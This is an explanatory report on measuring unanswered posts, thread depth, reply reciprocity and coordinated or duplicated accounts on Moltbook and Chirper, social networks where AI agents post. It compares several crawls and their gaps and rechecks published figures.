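# Measuring reply depth, reciprocity and duplicated content on social networks of AI agents

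## How Moltbook and Chirper work, and what is being measured

Moltbook and Chirper are social networks for AI agents. Both have the usual profiles, posts, replies, and likes or votes, but the text is written by language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Chirper opened in April 2023 and Moltbook in late January 2026. On both sites, researchers can study a large population of language models writing to one another in public for months, which they could hardly do before. Much of the research so far measures how many messages get an answer, how far an exchange goes before it stops, how often two agents reply to each other, and how much of the text repeats something already on the site.

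### Moltbook

Moltbook, launched by the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht, works much like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, such as m/gaming, which resembles Reddit's r/gaming. Other agents can vote a post up or down, comment on it and reply to one another's comments. The votes add up to a score, which the feed can use to rank posts. Agents can also follow one another, subscribe to submolts and create new ones. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) describe these mechanics in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* and note that every new agent joins five submolts by default, including m/general and m/introductions.

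Officially, people can only watch Moltbook. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) quotes the line "Humans welcome to observe" from the homepage. Agents use the site through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program can send to another over the internet. To post, an agent's program sends a title, a text and the name of a submolt. Before that, a program on the owner's computer or server has a language model write the message, so Moltbook receives only the finished text.

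Most of these programs are copies of OpenClaw, a free, open-source assistant that people install on their own machines to carry out tasks. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the owner connects the program to Moltbook by adding a "skill", a text file of instructions. The program then visits the site on a schedule called the heartbeat.

Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was acquiring Moltbook, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). Moltbook is still running. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia followed it until 6 October 2026, when it was receiving roughly 10,000 new posts and several tens of thousands of new comments a day. The number of agents active per week peaked at about 124,000 just after launch and has since fallen by more than a factor of ten. Figures from February therefore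 come from a much more crowded site than figures from September.

### What an account proves

*Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an investigation of Moltbook by the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes how an account is created. A person tells their agent to read a file of instructions. The agent then registers and receives an access key and a link for its owner. The owner claims the account by following the link, confirming an email address and posting a verification code on X. Accounts whose owners have not done this are unclaimed.

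Registering an account on Moltbook takes one API call with no authentication, as Zerhoudi and colleagues point out, so a short script can open accounts in bulk. Exame reports that on 1 October 2026 Moltbook's own counters showed 2.92 million registered agents, of which 214,000 (7.3%) were claimed, meaning linked to a human operator. De Marzo and colleagues found that about 185,000 accounts posted or commented in the site's first eight months. Moltbook says agents must be claimed before they can post, comment or vote, but *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* describes the link to a human operator as optional.

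Even a claimed account shows only that someone with an email address and an X account once claimed it, and that person may have claimed many others. De Marzo and colleagues report that Wiz, a cloud-security company, investigated Moltbook in its first weeks and found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents then registered, an average of 88 each. Two accounts that reply to each other may therefore belong to the same person.

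The account also does not show who writes the posts, since a person can type the same commands that a program would send. In an Associated Press report that Fortune (2026) carried in February, Gal Nagli of Wiz said that nobody can verify whether an agent or a person posing as one wrote a given post. Nagli had also gained access to credentials that let him pose as any agent and rewrite any post, and Moltbook then fixed the flaw. Later in February the site added a reverse CAPTCHA, a puzzle in garbled text that a language model can solve in the time allowed and a person usually cannot. This keeps out somebody typing by hand, but as Exame observes, a person can still set up a program to have an AI solve the puzzle and then publish the content.

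The blogger Scott Alexander has argued, in a post that DW summarises, that people cannot be typing what appears on Moltbook because there are too many comments and they come too fast. This is a good argument about most of the comments but a weak one about any particular post, since a person needs only a minute or two to write a post that later spreads widely.

Alexander expects the instructions given to agents to vary widely, from "post about whatever you want" to an order to post on a set topic. A program on a schedule needs no human command for each action, so it can look independent even when its owner has chosen its aims and subjects. These cases look alike from outside, and *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) acknowledges that its data cannot show whether a given account is autonomous, human-directed or human-operated.

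Strictly speaking, an agent is an account whose posts and comments come from a language model running in a program, usually set up by a human owner. Researchers call every account that writes on Moltbook an agent, although an unknown share of those accounts don't meet the strict definition.

### Chirper

Chirper resembles X more than Reddit, and users don't connect their own programs to it. A person writes a short description of a character's identity, interests and personality, and the platform then runs the character, according to *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026). *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) reports that each character normally has a backstory, which is the owner's description, and a memory of its own past posts and actions. At each step the platform prompts the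 language model to choose from a list of actions. It can write a post, reply, like or dislike, follow or unfollow, search the web, search other characters' posts, look at what is trending, or fetch posts that tag it. In the first months the model was ChatGPT, according to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023); Fadaei and colleagues report a pool of several models over the year to April 2024. Because the platform runs the characters, there is largely no doubt about whether a person typed a given post. However, any habits the characters share may come from the platform's software and prompts, which drive all of them. The data in both 2026 papers stop in the spring of 2024, so they describe only Chirper's first year or so.

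### One thread, drawn as a tree and as a graph

Suppose agent A posts in m/gaming, "Which board game do language models play worst?" Agents B, C, D and E each comment on the post. A replies to B's comment, and nobody writes anything after that.

| Comment | Author | Answers | Depth | Arrow in the reply graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | the post | 1 | B → A |
| 2 | C | the post | 1 | C → A |
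| 3 | D | the post | 1 | D → A |
| 4 | E | the post | 1 | E → A |
| 5 | A | comment 1 | 2 | A → B |

The post and its five comments form a thread, which is a tree with the post at the root and each comment attached to the post or comment it answers. A comment's depth is the number of steps from it up to the post. The comments by B, C, D and E answer the post directly, so they have depth 1. A's reply to B's comment has depth 2. A thread's depth is that of its deepest comment, here 2. De Marzo and colleagues also measure a thread's width, the largest number of comments at any one depth, which here is 4. Without A's reply the thread would be flat, meaning that it has comments but none of them has received a reply.

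A reply graph is built from the same messages, but its points are agents. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first has replied to something the second wrote, and a comment on a post counts as a reply to the post's author. The example gives the five arrows in the table. Only A and B have arrows in both directions. No arrow joins C and D, although they wrote under the same post, perhaps seconds apart.

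Depth and reciprocity can vary independently, so a study that reports only one of them leaves out information about the other. If B now answered A's reply, the new comment would be at depth 3, but the reply graph would not change because it already has an arrow from B to A. A chain of ten comments, each answering the last and each from an agent that appears nowhere else in the thread, is ten deep but has no reciprocal replies. If A comments once on B's post and B comments once on A's, the graph has arrows both ways, though both threads may have no replies below the first level.

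Both drawings also omit what agents do without writing, such as reading a thread and voting on it. Research on Chirper often uses a follow graph, in which an arrow from one character to another means that the first follows the second. A character can follow another without writing to it, so a follow graph can have many arrows between characters that have never exchanged a message.

### From posting to factions

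De Marzo and colleagues collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from Moltbook's first eight months. Volume is a poor guide to reply depth, reciprocity or duplication, though, because agents can post a lot without engaging with one another.

Suppose a site has 1,000 agents. Every day each agent writes one post, leaves one comment under a post by another agent chosen at random, and never looks at either again. After 30 days the site looks busy, with 30,000 posts and 30,000 comments, an average of one comment per post. But no comment has received a reply, so every thread with comments is flat. Some pairs of agents will have commented on each other's posts by chance. On any day, a given agent has a 1 in 999 chance of picking another given agent, or about 3% over the 30 days. The chance that each picks the other is 3% of 3%, or a little under 0.09%. Of the 499,500 possible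 pairs, about 29,000 will have had some contact. About 440 of those, or 1.5%, will have had contact in both directions, but none will have had a conversation.

A site like this could still qualify as a social network under the standard 2007 definition by danah boyd and Nicole Ellison, which Zerhoudi and colleagues use. The definition requires profiles, lists of connections, and a way to browse those connections. Moltbook has all three, and the imaginary site could too. The definition doesn't require members to interact, so their interaction has to be measured separately.

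Reply data matter most for claims about groups. Posts about a group are weak evidence that it exists, because a language model can easily write them. Moltbook became famous partly for "Crustafarianism", a crustacean-themed religion that its agents posted about, but those posts alone don't show that a sect formed. A faction is a group of agents that deal mainly with one another, keep their membership over time, and act together in opposition to others. Reply data can help show whether a group meets most of these conditions.

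Agents that deal with one another should at least reply to one another, so a site where comments rarely get replies offers little basis for a faction. The replies should also go both ways. An account that never answers its ten thousand commenters has only an audience, and it appears in the reply graph as the center of a star, with arrows pointing in and none pointing out. The contact also has to last. Six agents arguing under one post for an afternoon can produce a dense, reciprocal graph, but it records only one conversation if they never meet again. Testing for lasting contact requires looking for the same pairs days or weeks later, so a single snapshot of the site is not enough.

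Reply data alone cannot establish whether agents have formed factions. Agents could act together by voting for each other's posts or through Moltbook's private messages, which public comment data do not include. Their owners could also coordinate them elsewhere. Limited replies between agents therefore make factions less likely but do not rule them out. Extensive replies would not prove that factions exist either, because a group of agents that discussed chess every day with the same partners would pass every test in the last paragraph. Evidence of a faction would also have to include opposition to others, either in what the agents write or in how they vote.

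Copied text makes apparent agreement between accounts harder to interpret. When two hundred accounts post the same slogan, the cause could be a movement or one owner with a script and two hundred access keys. A count of duplicates can't distinguish between the two, but it gives an idea of how much of the apparent agreement a script could have produced.

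## Collecting the posts and rebuilding the threads

Almost every published figure about Moltbook is based on a crawl, in which a program requests posts and comments from the site's API and saves the responses. The researcher then links them into threads and a reply graph. A comment missing from the crawl can make a thread look shallower than it was or an exchange look one-sided.

### From API records to threads

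*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), a comparison of Moltbook with Reddit, describes how a script collects the posts. The script requests up to 100 posts at a time, newest first, and each response includes a marker that the script sends back to get the next batch, until no posts remain. The comments on each post usually take a separate request.

Each comment comes with an identifier, text, author, time and the identifier of its parent, the comment it answers. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) states that the parent field is empty if the comment answers the post directly. The parent fields are therefore enough to rebuild the whole thread.

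Before rebuilding the threads, the researcher has to remove repeated records, because a crawler that returns to a thread for new comments often saves the old ones again. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, started with 226,173 rows of comments and kept the latest record for each identifier, which left 223,317. Zerhoudi and colleagues removed 14,556 repeats from 6.7 million comments. Leaving repeats in would inflate the comment count but wouldn't change the reply graph, since a second copy of a reply adds no new arrow. The researcher must keep comments that have the same words but different identifiers, because they are separate comments and deleting them would hide the copying that researchers want to measure.

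Eziz then checked that every comment belonged to a post in the data, that every parent comment was there too, and that no comment was older than the post or comment it answered. The data passed all these checks. However, 906 comments (0.41%) had no author, so they could be placed in a thread but could not add an arrow to a reply graph.

Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, draw the arrows of the reply graph as in the board-game example but leave out agents' replies to themselves. If the crawl failed to save a comment's parent, treating the comment as a direct answer to the post would give it the wrong depth and could point its arrow at the wrong agent.

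### The main datasets

Holtz (2026) made the earliest of the main crawls, reported in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, on 31 January, when Moltbook was three and a half days old. Hou and Ji ran theirs on the morning of 2 February and obtained a graph with 161,320 directed edges.

Eziz used the Moltbook Observatory Archive, a public collection described in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026). The archive's collector requests the 50 newest posts from Moltbook every two minutes. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) used nine days of data from the same archive in *Agents in the Wild*, so their results and Eziz's are not independent evidence.

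Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, went through Moltbook's Top, New and Discussed feeds to the end, then fetched each post with its comments. They wanted text for training language models, so they masked personal information and replaced spam with placeholders. *Autoreflection* (2026) uses a dataset that Xirui Li compiled over nearly the same period. Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *MoltGraph*, built a dataset to help detect accounts that act together.

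| Source | Window in 2026 | Agents | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 6,159 | 13,875 | 115,031 |
| Hou and Ji | to 2 February | 17,417 | – | – |
| Eziz | 28 January–4 February | over 25,000 | 119,677 | 223,317 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January–5 February | 27,269 | 137,485 | 345,580 |
| Brach and colleagues | 27 January–7 February | 34,905 (post authors) | 232,000 | 2.2 million |
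| *Autoreflection* | 27 January–8 February | about 39,700 | 290,251 | 1.84 million |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | 28 January–26 February | 11,874 | 57,465 | 101,500 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 120,811 (post authors) | 1.31 million | 6.7 million |
| *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* | 27 January–29 March | 175,036 | about 2.2 million | about 11.3 million |
| Gautam and colleagues | 27 January–14 April | 175,886 (post authors) | 2.62 million | 1.21 million |
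| De Marzo and colleagues | launch–6 October | about 185,000 | 4.2 million | 19.6 million |

A longer collection window doesn't guarantee a more complete dataset. Mukherjee and colleagues' dataset covers 30 days but has fewer than half as many posts as Zhang and colleagues' dataset, which covers nine. Li's dataset covers one more day than Brach and colleagues' and has 25% more posts, but about 17% fewer comments. The Observatory Archive has the second-largest number of posts in the table but only 1.21 million comments up to mid-April. According to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, Moltbook reported 14.3 million comments by 29 March, so the archive has less than 9% of them.

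### What the crawls miss

Very busy posts are hard to collect in full. Holtz could retrieve at most 1,000 comments per post, though he reports that only a few posts reached the limit. A similar limit helps explain why *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* covers 92.8% of posts but only 78.8% of comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues retrieved 25,786 comments from the most-commented post in their data, which supposedly had 99,463. Missing comments have little effect on figures that weight every thread equally, such as the share of threads that are flat, but they can greatly change figures that weight every comment equally, because a handful of posts can account for a large share of all comments.

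Other gaps affect a particular period. Eziz's data contain no comments for 41.7 hours, from the morning of 31 January to the early hours of 2 February (UTC), although they contain 38,166 posts from the same hours. Eziz thought that the collection had probably failed but could not rule out that the agents had stopped commenting. The likely explanation comes from Gautam and colleagues, whose collector began fetching comments regularly only on 2 February. Holtz's crawl also makes it unlikely that the agents had stopped commenting, since it contains about 57,600 comments from 30 January alone.

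Almost 99% of the comments in Eziz's data come from 63.5 hours between 2 and 4 February, although the data are often described as covering Moltbook's first week. Leaving out the few earlier comments hardly changed how often comments received replies or how fast. The gap is a bigger problem for counts of unanswered posts, since a post from 1 February can look unanswered in the archive only because nobody fetched its comments. Zhang and colleagues' data have the same problem.

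Posts can go missing too. The Observatory's collector can save at most 50 posts every two minutes, or 36,000 a day. That was enough in March and April, when a typical day had about 20,000 posts. On 9 February agents wrote about 371,000, and Gautam and colleagues estimate that they collected fewer than 10% of them.

Measurements of depth and reciprocity are damaged most when a crawl misses nested comments, the ones that answer other comments. As an example, we can extend the board-game thread from the previous section, in which B, C, D and E have commented on A's post and A has replied to B. Now B answers that reply, C replies to D's comment, and D answers C. The thread has eight comments and is three levels deep. The table shows what a researcher would measure if the crawl missed some of them.

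| Measure | Complete thread | Depth-3 comments missing | All nested comments missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Thread depth | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Comments with a reply | 4 of 8 (50%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 0 of 4 |
| Edge reciprocity (arrows with a return arrow) | 4 of 7 (57%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 0 of 4 |
| Pair reciprocity (pairs with replies both ways) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0 of 4 |

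A crawl that saves only top-level comments lowers measured depth because it misses the deepest comments. It usually lowers measured reciprocity too, because agents answer each other within a thread in nested comments. If B comments on A's post and A replies, the crawl records B's comment but not A's reply. Losing the nested comments can occasionally raise measured reciprocity instead, as it would if they were all one-way remarks.

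Zerhoudi and colleagues' first crawl missed some nested comments because the API offers no way to page through deep threads. They collected 7,243 busy posts again at full depth, about 1.4% of the posts with comments. Any nested comments still missing from the other threads would make those threads look flatter than they were.

Losing entire threads also lowers measured reciprocity, even if every remaining thread is complete. For example, if each pair of agents in contact has exchanged exactly two comments, one under each agent's post, pair reciprocity is 100%. If a crawler then saves the comments for a random quarter of posts, the chance that it saves both of a pair's comments is 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16, and the chance that it saves at least one is 1 − (3/4 × 3/4), or 7/16. Only one in seven (14%) of the pairs that still appear in the data will look mutual.

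The Observatory Archive is close to this example. Gautam and colleagues found that 728,759 of its posts have comments according to Moltbook's own counter, but the archive contains comments for only 173,157 of them (23.8%). The bias is probably milder than in the example, because the missing threads are not random and two agents that answer each other within one thread will often be saved or lost together. Even so, a low reciprocity figure from this archive partly reflects how few threads the collector fetched.

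### Which accounts to count

Researchers also have to decide which accounts to count. Most registered agents have never written anything, so including them would push per-agent averages toward zero. Holtz counted only the 6,159 accounts with at least one post or comment, then left 178 of them out of the reply graph because they had posted but never commented or received a comment.

Keeping only claimed accounts, which have a human owner on record, would make the site look much smaller and more responsive. In Eziz's data, unclaimed accounts wrote about 91% of the comments with a known author, and their comments received replies about half as often as those by claimed accounts. Mukherjee and colleagues keep both kinds of account, since either can take part in coordinated activity.

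A harder choice is whether to count accounts or the people who operate them. If one person runs ten accounts that all reply to one another, the reply graph gains 90 arrows, all reciprocated. Counting by operator would merge the ten accounts into a single point and remove those arrows. Merging can also raise reciprocity. If an outside account replies to one of this person's accounts and gets an answer only from another, neither reply counts as reciprocated until the person's two accounts are merged.

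Counting operators requires knowing who they are, and researchers mostly have to guess from behavior. Zhang and colleagues looked for these signs:

- **Names.** They grouped accounts whose names differ only in a number at the end and found 301 groups. The largest had 141 accounts, all called "coalition_node_" plus a number.
- **Timing.** They divided time into ten-minute windows and, for each pair of accounts, divided the number of windows in which both were active by the number in which at least one was. They flagged 160 pairs that scored above 0.5. The highest-scoring pair shared 61 of 64 windows, a score of 0.95.
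- **Identical text.** They looked for the same post or comment under different names. One command for minting a cryptocurrency token called CLAW appeared 2,411 times under 136 names.
- **Self-replies.** They flagged 1,183 accounts that commented on their own posts.

At least one of these signs appeared in 3,734 accounts (13.7%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that nearly one in seven agents is part of a coordinated campaign, but the count can't support that, because an account needs only one sign to be included and each sign has an innocent explanation. Different people can pick the same name and add a number. Unrelated agents on the same heartbeat schedule can repeatedly wake up in the same ten minutes. People who want the same token may all post the same command, perhaps copied from the same instructions.

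Self-replies are the weakest sign, since they are not evidence of who runs any other account. If none of the 1,183 accounts that replied to themselves had shown another sign, removing them would leave 2,551 accounts, or 9.4%. Only twenty accounts showed three or more signs.

The method can also miss accounts under common control. An owner who gives each agent an ordinary name and its own instructions and schedule may leave none of these traces, and a language model can easily reword a message for every account. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overlook more sophisticated coordination. The true share of accounts under common control could therefore be higher or lower than 13.7%.

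Mukherjee and colleagues identify coordination by timing alone. They record a "coordination episode" when a minimum number of agents act on the same post or comment within a few minutes, soon after it appears. On a site where agents answer new posts within seconds, a popular post can meet this test without any planning. They warn that nobody has confirmed their labels, and they don't treat coordination as a sign of bad intent.

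Records of ownership would be better evidence than behavior, but the available ones conflict. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 106,916 X accounts linked to agents' profiles, found only eight linked to more than one agent, and concluded that Moltbook has no bot farms. That is hard to reconcile with Wiz's finding that the average owner had dozens of agents. Part of the difference may be that the profiles cover only agents with a linked X account, while Wiz counted every registration. The X accounts are also poor evidence of 106,916 separate people. The median account has no followers, and 71% have neither a profile picture nor a description, as one would expect if some owners had opened X accounts just to claim more agents.

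## Measuring unanswered posts and shallow threads

Low engagement on Moltbook can mean that posts get no comments, that comments get no replies, or that threads stop after a level or two. Reports often don't distinguish between these, though a site can do well on one and badly on another. In Moltbook's first days, almost every post got comments, but few of the comments got replies.

### Posts that get a comment

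In Holtz's crawl of the first three and a half days, 94.6% of posts had at least one comment. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 40.4% over 40 days, and *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* reports 28.0% over 61 days.

Much of the fall comes from posts that nobody meant as conversation. Outside developers brought to Moltbook a scheme called MBC-20, in which an agent claims units of a cryptocurrency token ("mints" them) by publishing a short line of code as a post. A program elsewhere reads these posts and credits the tokens. According to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, minting and other token transactions made up 62.8% of all posts, and only 8.2% of them got a comment, against 61.3% of posts in ordinary language. Weighting the two rates by their share of posts gives the overall figure:

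0.628 × 8.2% + 0.372 × 61.3% = 28.0%

Excluding the token posts therefore raises the share from 28.0% to 61.3%, which closes half the gap to Holtz's 94.6%. Something other than the token posts must explain the remaining half.

Some posts went unanswered because agents kept posting after commenting had fallen sharply. Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded a peak of 2.2 million comments in one day between 4 and 6 February. On 11 and 12 February, they recorded up to 148,897 new posts a day and fewer than 10,000 comments. Even if each of those comments had gone to a different new post, fewer than 7% of the 148,897 posts would have received one. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute these swings to changes in the instructions that Moltbook gives its agents.

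Spam floods played a smaller part. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of harmful posts on Moltbook by the security company 10a Labs, describes two campaigns on 31 January by a pair of accounts that probably had the same operator. Together they published 7,179 posts, 4,999 of them in a single minute. These were about 0.5% of the posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, so they hardly affect the 40.4% figure. But they amount to more than half the size of Holtz's dataset of 13,875 posts, and all but one appeared after his window closed at 11:30 UTC that day. If they had fallen inside it and drawn no comments, his 94.6% would have been about 62%. One operator's posts from a single afternoon can therefore change a share measured over a few days on a new site.

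Long posts get responses far more often than short ones. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 16.6% of posts with ten words or fewer got a comment or some other response, against 84.8% of posts with at least 500 words. They treat length as a sign of content that attracts engagement. Some of this difference must come from token posts, though, which have a median length of 78 characters and rarely attract comments whatever their length. They also report a 95.8% response rate for agents with more than 1,000 karma, the points that agents collect from votes. Karma is a doubtful explanation for this rate, because agents tend to gain karma when their posts attract attention.

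Averages also depend on whether they include posts with no comments. *Interaction Theater* (2026), which pools three public collections of Moltbook data, reports a median of four comments per post and a mean of 10.1. But the pool has 800,730 posts and about 3.5 million comments, or 4.4 comments per post. A mean of 10.1 is possible only if the calculation leaves out posts without comments, which would mean that about 350,000 posts (44%) received comments. The median of four presumably leaves out the same posts, since the median over the whole pool would be zero.

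Posts that get a comment usually get the first one within a minute. The median wait was 24 seconds in Holtz's data and 16 seconds in Zhang and colleagues'. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a median of 55 seconds, with 80.6% of first comments arriving within five minutes and 7.5% taking more than a day. Posts published shortly before a crawl therefore account for little of the unanswered share, since most of them had been up long enough to receive a first comment.

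### Comments that get a reply

Holtz found that 94.6% of posts had comments, but only 6.5% of comments had a reply. Eziz found that 9.6% of comments had a reply in the Observatory Archive's data up to 4 February.

Some studies don't report the share of comments that received a reply, but they do report how many comments are nested, which gives an upper limit. Each nested comment answers exactly one other comment, so the number of comments with a reply can't exceed the number of nested comments. It can be smaller, because one comment may receive several replies. In *Interaction Theater*'s pool, 5.0% of comments are nested, so at most 5.0% received a reply. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the limit is 11.2%. Both limits would be higher if the crawlers missed any nested comments.

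A reply rate also depends on when the data stop. A comment posted two minutes before collection ended may have received a reply afterward, which the data would miss. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Eziz handles this with a time limit. A one-hour limit means dropping comments that had no reply and were less than an hour old when the data ended, then calculating the share of remaining comments that got a reply within an hour of being posted.

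He finds that 9.42% of comments got a reply within five minutes and 9.82% within an hour. Among comments that got a reply, the median wait was 4.55 seconds. Ninety percent of first replies came within 50 seconds and 98% within five minutes. A comment that has gone five minutes without a reply has a less than 1 in 200 chance of getting one in the next 55 minutes.

The one-hour figure is slightly too high. It exceeds the 9.60% of comments in the data that ever received a reply, which would be impossible if both figures described the same comments. Eziz's rule removes 5,844 recent comments without replies but keeps recent comments that already had one, so it overrepresents comments with replies. If comments from the last hour drew replies at the usual rate, keeping only comments with a full hour of follow-up would give a one-hour figure of about 9.6%. The rise after the first five minutes would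 then be even smaller than Eziz reports.

Measuring how often replies come separately from how fast they come also shows which has room to improve. The five-minute rate would have risen only from 9.42% to 9.61% if all the late replies had arrived within five minutes, but to 98% if every comment had received a reply at the existing speeds. Eziz offers this comparison as a guide to the bottleneck and warns that it does not show what any change to the site would achieve.

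The 9.6% reply rate has three limitations. It includes agents' replies to their own comments, and Zhang and colleagues found that 8.0% of replies on Moltbook went to the replying agent's own content. It also gives busy threads more weight. When Eziz took only one comment from each thread, the share with a reply fell to 7.2%. Nearly all the comments also date from two and a half days in early February. Of the 2,856 earlier comments, only 30 got a reply, with a median wait of more than eight minutes, though Eziz considers these too few to say much about.

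#### Differences between submolts and accounts

Eziz sorted submolts into six types and found that the reply rate was several times higher in one of them.

| Type of submolt | Comments | Share with a reply | Median wait | 90% of replies came within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social/Casual | 189,765 | 10.95% | 4.5 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Builder/Technical | 8,396 | 1.72% | 104 seconds | 7 minutes |
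| Philosophy/Meta | 5,831 | 1.80% | 103 seconds | 48 minutes |
| Creative | 433 | 1.62% | 29 seconds | 78 seconds |
| Spam/Low-Signal | 2,495 | 0.88% | 79 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Other | 16,396 | 2.26% | 90 seconds | 6 minutes |

The Social/Casual type includes m/general and m/introductions, which every new agent joins by default. It accounts for 85% of the comments and 97% of those that got a reply. In the other submolts combined, about 650 of 33,551 comments (1.9%) got a reply. Replies there are also slower. In the Philosophy/Meta submolts, one reply in ten took longer than 48 minutes. The rule that replies come at once or not at all therefore fits the default communities best.

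The table doesn't prove that casual talk attracts more replies than philosophy. Eziz assigned the types from keywords in submolt names, but agents can also discuss consciousness in m/general. The Social/Casual submolts still ranked above the Philosophy/Meta ones when he tried other keyword lists, but no such list can separate the posts within m/general by topic. The difference may be between a few crowded default communities and all the others.

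Comments by claimed accounts, which have a known owner, got a reply within five minutes 18.95% of the time, against 8.48% for unclaimed accounts. The median waits were nearly the same, at 4.42 and 4.59 seconds, but 90% of the replies to claimed accounts came within 6 seconds, while the same share for unclaimed accounts took up to 63 seconds. Eziz treats the comparison as exploratory because many of these comments share a thread or an author, so a few prolific accounts could produce much of the difference. In a statistical model that allows for this and for the type of submolt, the estimated advantage of claimed accounts is still positive, but its 95% confidence interval includes zero.

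### How deep threads go

Studies of Moltbook number the levels of a thread differently. This report follows Holtz, who gives a direct comment on a post depth 1, while Zhang and colleagues give it depth 0. Zhang and colleagues' maximum depth of 4 is therefore the same as Holtz's maximum of 5. Zhang and colleagues also find 0.09% of comments at depth 2 or beyond, which is depth 3 or beyond on Holtz's scale.

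Studies also average depth differently. Holtz reports a mean comment depth of 1.07, averaged over all comments. Eziz reports a mean maximum depth of 1.38, averaged over the deepest comment in each thread. For example, a thread with nine direct comments and one reply to a comment has a mean comment depth of 1.1 and a maximum depth of 2.

#### The branching calculation

Eziz also reports the average number of replies at each level of a thread. Posts with at least one comment received an average of 5.57 direct comments. Each direct comment received an average of 0.153 replies, and each of those replies received an average of 0.008.

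| Depth | Calculation | Comments per thread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 5.57 |
| 2 | 5.57 × 0.153 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 5.57 × 0.153 × 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Total | 5.57 × (1 + 0.153 + 0.153 × 0.008) | 6.43 |

The total matches the observed average of 6.43 comments per thread. This is a check on the figures rather than a prediction, since the averages and the total come from the same threads. The table also gives a mean comment depth of about 1.13, so most of the apparent difference between Holtz's 1.07 and Eziz's 1.38 comes from the choice of average.

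Threads die out because each comment produces fewer than one reply on average. If comments averaged 0.153 replies at every level, 1,000 direct comments would lead to 153 comments at depth 2, about 23 at depth 3 and fewer than 4 at depth 4. With an average of 0.9 the decline would be slower, but each level would outnumber the one above it only if the average exceeded one.

On Moltbook the reply rate also drops sharply between levels, from 0.153 to 0.008. The drop comes where a conversation would begin. When a post's author replies to a commenter, the commenter's answer would be at depth 3, and hardly any agents wrote one in the first week.

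#### Results across the crawls

| Source | Direct comments, as a share of all comments | At depth 3 or beyond | Deepest comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 93% | – | 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 88.8% | 0.09% of comments | 5 |
| Eziz | 87% | about 0.1% of comments | 5 |
| *Interaction Theater* | 95.0% | – | – |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | – | 0.5% of threads | 47 |

The maximum of 47 is a poor guide to how conversation on the site developed. It comes from a single thread, and a dataset of 519,297 threads is far more likely to include an extreme case than Holtz's dataset of about 13,000. In the larger dataset, 85.6% of threads with comments were flat.

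Holtz's finding that 5.0% of threads are "deep chains" is inconsistent with his other results. A deep chain must reach at least depth 4, but only about 7% of the comments in his data are nested, and with a mean comment depth of 1.07, nearly all of those must be at depth 2. That leaves too few deeper comments for 5.0% of threads to be deep chains.

De Marzo and colleagues, whose data run to October 2026, found that only 13.2% of threads with 25 to 99 comments were flat. The median thread in this range reached depth 3. These results at first look very different from Zerhoudi and colleagues'.

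Most of the difference in the share of flat threads comes from thread size. If each comment has a 9.6% chance of getting a reply, independently of the others, a thread with *n* comments is flat with probability (1 − 0.096)ⁿ.

| Comments in the thread | Chance that it is flat |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 25 | 8% |

The median thread in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had two different commenters, so this reply rate would produce a flat share of about 85.6%, even before allowing for the nested comments that their crawler missed. Eziz's median thread had five comments. His mean maximum depth of 1.38 implies that about 62% of threads were flat, because almost none went beyond depth 2. De Marzo and colleagues' flat share of 13.2% is a little higher than the 8% expected for a thread of 25 comments. A single low reply rate can therefore account for all of these figures, and the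 share of flat threads is weak evidence about agents' behavior unless thread size is known.

However, thread size does not explain the median depth of 3. At the rates that Eziz measured, a thread with 25 comments would have about 22 direct comments and three at depth 2. Only about 3% of such threads would reach depth 3, yet in De Marzo and colleagues' data at least half do. After the first week, agents may have become more likely to continue an exchange. Busy threads may also have attracted unusually persistent agents from the beginning. De Marzo and colleagues pool eight months of threads, so their figure doesn't show when the deeper exchanges took place.

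As discussions on Moltbook get longer, they mostly get wider. De Marzo and colleagues found that depth grows roughly as the number of comments to the power 0.1, and width as that number to the power 1.1. A thread with four times as many comments is only about 1.15 times as deep, but 4.6 times as wide. Long threads are also unusual, since a post with 24 comments is at the 95th percentile in *Interaction Theater*'s pool. De Marzo and colleagues left out threads with 100 or more comments. These are 0.49% of posts but hold about 62% of all comments, so the shape of the largest discussions remains mostly unmeasured.

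#### Why a power of the reply rate gives the wrong depth

Eziz estimates the chance that a thread reaches a given depth from the reply rate alone. If *q* is the chance that a comment gets a reply, he approximates the chance of reaching depth *K* as *q* to the power *K* − 1. With *q* at 9.42%, the chance is 9.42% for depth 2 and 0.9% for depth 3.

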